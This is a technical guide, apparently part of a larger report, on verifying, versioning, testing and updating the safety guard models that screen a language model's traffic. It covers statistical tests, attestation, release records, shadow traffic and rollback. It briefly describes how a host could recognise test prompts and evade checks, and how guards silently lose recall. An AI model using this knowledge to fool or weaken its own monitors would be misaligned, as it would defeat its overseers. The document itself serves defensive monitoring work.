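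#### Statistical tests of identity

A protected model's output is usually partly random, so two answers to the same prompt can differ even if the model has not changed. The operator has to collect many answers from a trusted copy and from the endpoint, then test whether both sets could plausibly come from the same model.

Suppose the trusted copy begins 30 percent of its answers to a certain prompt with the same word. If a replacement did so 50 percent of the time, about 90 answers from each would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. If the replacement did so 24 percent of the time, the operator would need about 860 answers from each. Close relatives of the original model therefore take many more answers to detect. A daily test with a 5 percent risk would raise about 18 false alarms a year, so an operator should repeat a failed test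 before acting on it.

What a test measures can matter more than how many answers it collects. Compressing Mistral-7B's working memory to 4 bits changed many individual responses but hardly affected the overall refusal rate, so a test that compared only refusal rates would probably have missed it. Comparing the answers to each prompt separately would have been much more likely to detect it.

Like fixed prompts, a statistical test is weak against a host that can recognise it. It also shows similarity only on the prompts it uses. Two sets of weights can behave alike on those prompts and differ on others, so a pass does not prove that the endpoint loaded the exact files the operator chose.

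#### Hardware attestation

Only hardware attestation can connect an endpoint to particular files. Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area designed to keep out the machine's owner. The processor measures the software that starts there and signs a statement about it. Liu and Tsai treat attestation as an alternative to repeating a conversion, because the signed statement can identify the program that ran and the inputs it used.

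To identify a guard, the software in the sealed area has to hash the weights, template and settings as it loads them, and include those hashes in the signed statement. The operator compares them with the hashes of the tested files. Each request for a statement should contain a new random number so the host can't reuse an old one. The encrypted connection also has to end inside the sealed area. Otherwise the host could present a genuine statement from one machine and send answers from another.

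This means the operator doesn't have to take the host's word for which model is running, but still has to trust the maker of the processor and the measured software. The host also needs suitable hardware and must agree to provide the statements. Every update to the software or the model changes the expected hashes, so the operator has to maintain a list of approved values.

According to Kliukovkin, KServe can already decrypt models inside a trusted execution environment, which keeps the weights secret. But this sealed hardware alone doesn't let a caller check which weights produced an answer.

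Fixed test prompts are still useful alongside a valid attestation. Sending them through the whole application can reveal a wrong threshold or a misread category code, even when the endpoint has loaded the right guard.

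## Updating either model without losing protection

Once an operator knows that the right files are running, they must then decide when to replace them. A pinned guard keeps the files the operator tested but misses all later improvements and fixes. A guard that follows the repository's main branch gets those changes at its next restart, before the operator has tested them. The protected model poses the same problem, and changing either model can make the test results for the pair out of date.

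### The case for a fixed guard

An operator who keeps a guard at a fixed version knows how well it performed in the acceptance test, and newer guards are not reliably better. *RealGuard* (2026) compared Llama Guard 3 and Llama Guard 4 on six test sets. Llama Guard 4, the newer and larger model, had the lower F1 score on all six, with a weighted average of 65.5 against 68.8 for Llama Guard 3.

Updating a guard to its newest version can also weaken its protection. *Semalith v1.4* (Addagada, 2026) documents several versions of a small classifier for financial services. Version 1.2 was trained on more harmless examples, and its recall on prompt injections fell so far that Addagada withdrew it. Version 1.4 learned more about financial subjects, but its F1 on ToxicChat, a set of chatbot conversations, fell from 62.4 to 53.8. Addagada still recommends version 1.3 for moderating conversations.

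A new release can also be malicious. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* describes a September 2025 attack on chalk, debug and about a dozen other JavaScript packages, which together had more than 2 billion downloads a week. The attacker obtained a maintainer's login and published altered versions, which stayed available for about two hours. Automatic update tools can pick up a release within minutes, but a project pinned to an older version would not have received the altered one.

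### The case for automatic updates

Pinning a guard keeps its files the same, so it can't adapt when users' requests change. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard run by the security company Sangfor. The version deployed on March 30, 2026 caught only 42.6 percent of harmful requests about gambling, a subject its training had not covered. A later version caught 98.9 percent. An operator who stayed on the March version would have missed more than half of these requests, even though that version had passed its tests.

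Sangfor's automated process retrains the guard against a new threat in 16 to 24 hours, including about 2 hours of staff time. The manual process took 40 to 90 hours and could handle at most three or four threats a month. From April to June, the automated process dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. These are the company's own results, mostly on its own traffic, though the guard also did well on attacks reproduced from published research.

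Pinned versions also tend to stay in place for too long. *On the Freshness of Pinned Dependencies in Maven* (2025) calls a software package held at an old version when a newer one exists a "stale pin", and warns that such pins can miss security fixes. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi et al., 2026) studied 323 open-source projects that use public models. Developers added, removed or replaced a model in 406 of 2,814 release-to-release steps, about a third as often as they changed software libraries. The study did not count new commits under an unchanged model name, so it can't show how old the models' files were, but it suggests that many teams rarely reconsider their choice of model.

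Sangfor tests every new version before release and deploys it only if its F1 is at least 95 on the new threat and has fallen by no more than 5 points on any earlier threat. An unpinned server has no such test. It also never receives a successor that the developer publishes in a separate repository, as Meta did with Llama Guard 3.

Suppose a service gets 10,000 harmful requests a day, 100 of them of a new kind, and that Sangfor's gambling figures apply to those 100. If the operator spends a day testing an update before deploying it, the guard misses 57 of the 100 instead of 1, or 56 more. Now suppose that one update in ten lowers recall on the other 9,900 requests by 5 percentage points and that the operator takes a week to notice. Each faulty update lets through about 3,500 more harmful requests, or about 350 per update on average. Testing is the better choice here, but it would not be if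 the new kind made up most of the harmful traffic.

### Detecting an update without installing it

An operator can learn of an update immediately and still keep the live servers on their pinned commits. According to Hugging Face's *Webhooks*, the hub can send a message to an operator's program whenever a chosen repository changes, even if someone else owns it. For a new commit, the message gives the branch and the old and new commit hashes. The hub also reports when an owner deletes or moves a repository. Messages can get lost, so the program should also compare the newest commit with the pinned one every day.

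The message should trigger the tests. GitHub's update tool, Dependabot, now waits three days before proposing a new version of a package, unless the update fixes a security flaw. GitHub chose this delay because maintainers and researchers usually find malicious packages within hours. A similar delay could help against malicious code in a model's repository, but it would help less against altered weights, which neither malware scanners nor other users are likely to notice.

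The operator has to test the two models together, since a guard's recall depends on which model wrote the answers. Guards that read embeddings, the numbers a model uses to represent text, depend on the model even more closely. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) found that small updates to the model can silently break such a guard, and recommends retraining the guard after every update. It also warns against relying on the guard's confidence scores alone to detect the failure.

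### A release record for the pair

A release record lists everything that can change how the protected model and its guard behave, so that the operator can reproduce the release or roll back to it. Mahmoudi and colleagues recommend recording a model's exact version and changing it only through an agreed review procedure, but a guarded application's record needs more than the version. The values in this example are illustrative except for the repository identifiers, and a real record would give the hashes in full.

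| Entry | Protected model | Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Repository identifier | meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | meta-llama/Llama-Guard-3-8B |
| Commit | 4e81… | b07c… |
| File hashes | List P-12, with a SHA-256 hash for each file | List G-7, with a SHA-256 hash for each file |
| Tokenizer and chat template | From the same commit, with hashes in P-12 | From the same commit, with hashes in G-7 |
| Inference software | Container image 91d3…, 16-bit, temperature 0.7 | Container image c52f…, 16-bit, temperature 0 |
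| Policy text | System prompt, version 6 | Prompts file, version 4, with 14 categories |
| Threshold | None | Block if the probability of "unsafe" is at least 0.5 |
| Parser | None | Version 3, which blocks any unexpected reply |
| Separate test results | 20 harmful answers to 1,000 harmful requests | 630 of 700 harmful answers caught, 28 of 1,400 harmless answers flagged |
| Test result for the pair | 2 harmful answers reached the user | Same test of 1,000 harmful requests |
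| Previous working pair | Release 26 | Release 26 |

The commit identifies the version the operator chose, and the file hashes let the operator check a copy even after the repository is gone. The tokenizer and template need their own entries because they can come from a different source than the weights. If the guard's instructions are in the application's prompts file, the record should also note that the server doesn't add the repository's template on top.

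For the inference software, the hash of the container image is more useful than vLLM's version number because it covers every package in the image. *Pinning Is Futile* (2025) modelled the risk of malicious package updates. For projects with at least 498 direct and indirect dependencies, pinning only the direct ones was futile and could be harmful.

The record should also include the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Mahmoudi and colleagues found that 73 of the 200 systems they scanned left it at the default, which varies between programs and can change over time. A guard that chooses its words at random could allow a message once and block it the next time.

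Addagada's classifier shows why the parser needs a version number. It has 22 labels, half of them for financial subjects, and the original code treated every label except "benign" as harmful. An ordinary question about a mortgage therefore counted as a false positive. Addagada changed the code to count only the labels for attacks and general harm, and the false-positive rate fell by 24 percent on average without any change to the weights. But one of the financial labels covers fraud and extortion, so messages with that label no longer count as harmful, and an operator who wants to block them would need a separate rule.

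The operator will probably have to write the record with little help from the models' developers. For *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) surveyed 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face and 95 who use them. The users made up for missing documentation by running their own tests and comparing several sources. A bill of materials could fill in some entries, but few projects have one yet.

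### From the hub to the users

#### The private mirror

An isolated machine first downloads the new commit, verifies the publisher's signature if there is one, and records the hashes. It saves the files beside the old version in a private mirror, which is the operator's own store of model files. The live servers load models only from the mirror and have read-only access to it.

#### Offline tests

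The operator then runs the old and new versions on a stored set of labelled examples. These regression tests check that the update has not broken something that used to work, and they can be very cheap to repeat. When the safety classifier in *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) changed version, the researchers reran all 4,324 test items for 14 US cents. In one test set, the old version had confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful answers and the new version passed 29, so the update hardly reduced this weakness.

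Labeling takes most of the effort. The operator can test a new guard on the stored answers, whose labels remain valid. But a new protected model writes new answers, which people have to label before the operator can measure the guard's recall on them.

The operator should set separate limits for recall and false positives. On role-play requests, Sangfor's March guard had a respectable F1 of 84.1 but flagged 66.9 percent of the harmless ones. The limits should also include a fixed minimum. Sangfor compares each version with the one before it, so a guard could lose up to 5 points on an old threat at every update and still pass. Sangfor's rule also covers only threats from earlier rounds. The fourth update went ahead even though F1 on a general moderation test had fallen from 77.8 to 73.8, and the fifth recovered most of that loss.

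#### Shadow traffic

An update that passes an offline test may not improve performance on new material. In *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), a monitoring system repaired safety classifiers and accepted only the repairs that passed a test. The accepted repairs improved recall on separate examples in 44 of 79 cases.

The next step is to send the new guard a copy of live traffic, called shadow traffic. The gateway records the new guard's verdicts but acts only on the old guard's. Staff can label the messages on which the guards disagree, plus a random sample of the rest, since both guards may miss the same harm. The copies contain users' private conversations and need the same protection as the originals.

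A new protected model can also answer shadow requests without users seeing the results. The operator has to disconnect the model's tools first, or the model might send a customer a duplicate email.

#### Partial release and rollback

In a partial release, the gateway sends a small share of conversations to the new pair. It should assign whole conversations, so that the same guard checks every message in a conversation. It should also switch the models, policy, threshold and parser together, since otherwise an old parser might read a new guard's replies.

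Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, 1 percent of them harmful, and sends 1 percent of its traffic to the new pair. That share contains 9,900 harmless requests and 100 harmful ones. If the false-positive rate rises from 2 to 4 percent, the guard blocks about 400 harmless requests instead of 200, which the operator would notice within a day. If recall falls from 90 to 85 percent, the guard blocks 5 fewer harmful requests, which nobody would notice. A partial release is useful for finding crashes, slow replies and wrong blocking, but it can't replace the offline test of recall.

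Rolling back to the previous working pair of guard and protected model is fastest if that pair is still running, because the operator then only has to redirect the gateway. The operator should decide in advance what would trigger a rollback, such as the guard missing a known harmful example or blocking twice the usual share of messages.

Rolling back to the previous pair of models may be unsafe. If the update was meant to stop an ongoing attack, rollback exposes users to it again. If the old container image has a flaw in its loading software, such as the one in Transformers before version 5.3.0, the operator should combine the old models with the repaired software and test that combination. The release record should mark any earlier release that is no longer safe.

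### How many examples the tests need

Suppose the current guard catches 90 percent of harmful examples, and the operator wants to detect a fall to 85 percent. At the 5 percent level, the test wrongly reports a difference between two equally good guards one time in twenty. With 80 percent power, it detects a real fall of this size four times in five. If each guard gets its own random sample, the number of harmful examples in each sample is

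n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) / (0.90 − 0.85)² ≈ 683.

The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for a 5 percent significance level (counting changes in either direction) and 80 percent power. A common variant of the formula gives 686, so 690 is a reasonable round number. The operator would need about 1,380 examples in all.

Giving both guards the same examples usually takes far fewer. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, sets out the formula for this paired design. If d is the share of examples on which the two guards disagree, it becomes

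n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − 0.05²) / 0.05².

| Disagreement (d) | Caught only by the old guard | Caught only by the new guard | Harmful examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 5 percent | 0 percent | About 150 |
| 10 percent | 7.5 percent | 2.5 percent | About 310 |
| 15 percent | 10 percent | 5 percent | About 460 |
| 22 percent | 13.5 percent | 8.5 percent | About 680 |

The last row shows the expected result if the two guards' errors were unrelated. Even then, the operator needs one set of 680 examples instead of two. In 40 comparisons of general language models, Kotawala found that the paired design typically needed less than half as many examples as the formula for independent samples (a median reduction of 2.15 times). Two versions of one guard may be more alike than the models in those comparisons, but the operator has to measure how often they disagree.

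Kotawala also warns that sample-size calculators are easy to misuse. With three of the five methods checked, applying a standard correction for pairing to the output gives about half the correct sample size (515 instead of 1,028 in one example).

These calculations assume correct labels and independent examples that resemble the application's own traffic. Seven hundred rewordings of 70 requests contain much less information than 700 separate requests. The formula is also approximate, and is least accurate in the first row of the table, where the result depends on only seven or eight disagreements.

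A test with 80 percent power would miss one in five real falls in the guard's catch rate to 85 percent, so finding no fall does not prove that there was none. A better rule is to release the guard only if the 95 percent confidence interval for the change excludes any fall the operator would not accept. With 310 examples, and the two guards disagreeing on 10 percent of them, the interval extends about 3.5 points either side of the measured change. If both guards caught the same number, the operator could therefore rule out a fall of 5 points.

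#### Tests without a miss

For the most dangerous subjects, the operator may want a guard that misses nothing in the test. A guard that misses 1 percent of such requests would catch all of 300 independent examples only 4.9 percent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). If a guard misses none of the 300, the operator can therefore be 95 percent confident that its miss rate is below about 1 percent. A single miss would raise that limit to about 1.6 percent.

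The limit applies only to the kind of example tested. Three hundred English requests about explosives provide little evidence about poisons, or about explosives in another language. If an operator tests 14 categories separately at the 5 percent level, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 51 percent.

#### Harmless examples

The test set needs harmless examples, because without them a guard that blocked everything would get a perfect score. Detecting a rise in the false-positive rate from 2 to 4 percent takes about 1,140 harmless examples in each of two independent samples. If the old and new guards judge the same examples, and the new one adds false positives without removing any, about 385 are enough. The set should include harmless requests on dangerous subjects, as Sangfor's training data does with requests for material that discourages gambling.

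Small differences in false positives can be due to chance. Version 1.4 of Addagada's classifier flagged none of 208 harmless requests to software agents, while version 1.3 flagged 0.5 percent, or one request. Addagada's confidence interval for version 1.4 extends to 1.8 percent.

### Checking the live guard

After the release, a program should regularly send the live guard a few messages whose correct verdicts are known, perhaps every five minutes. One clearly harmful message can reveal a guard that allows everything, and one clearly harmless message can reveal one that blocks everything.

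The program should send the messages through the gateway and separately to each replica. If a check fails, the program should alert staff and take the replica out of service. If all replicas fail, the application should block traffic or return to the previous pair. The operator should also repeat the full offline test periodically and add recent examples to it, because a pinned guard could keep passing an old test while missing new attacks.

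### When a repository disappears, changes owner or proves unsafe

If the owner deletes the repository, a server that loads from the mirror keeps working. The operator should keep the pin and disable any download under the old name. The operator should also start looking for a replacement, because no more fixes will come from that source.

Without a mirror, a failed download can be confusing. In the forum thread *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, aki0327 could not download the image model and asked for a reset of the account's licence status. Another user replied that the repository no longer existed and suggested a copy with the same content under a different owner. An application's error log on Hugging Face for the same model ends with "Invalid username or password", which could lead an operator to look for a faulty access token. Someone who had recorded the original file hashes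 could check whether the suggested copy matched.

After a transfer of ownership, the pinned pair can stay in service. The operator should find out who the new owner is and add the new identifier to the release record. The operator should also treat the next commit as a model from an unknown supplier and run the full set of tests on it, even if its description mentions only a small correction.

If the repository contains malicious code, rollback is not enough, because the code may already have stolen credentials or changed other files. The operator has to disconnect every server that loaded it, replace the credentials those servers could reach, and rebuild the servers from a clean image. The operator also needs to block the malicious files in the mirror, or a later rollback could bring them back.

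If the guard's weights are faulty, the operator can search the release records for their hash and return to the last pair of guard and protected model that did not include them. If no such pair exists, the operator can either switch to a different guard that has passed its own tests or close the affected part of the service. A different guard can also recheck answers stored while the faulty one was in use, to find harmful answers that reached users.
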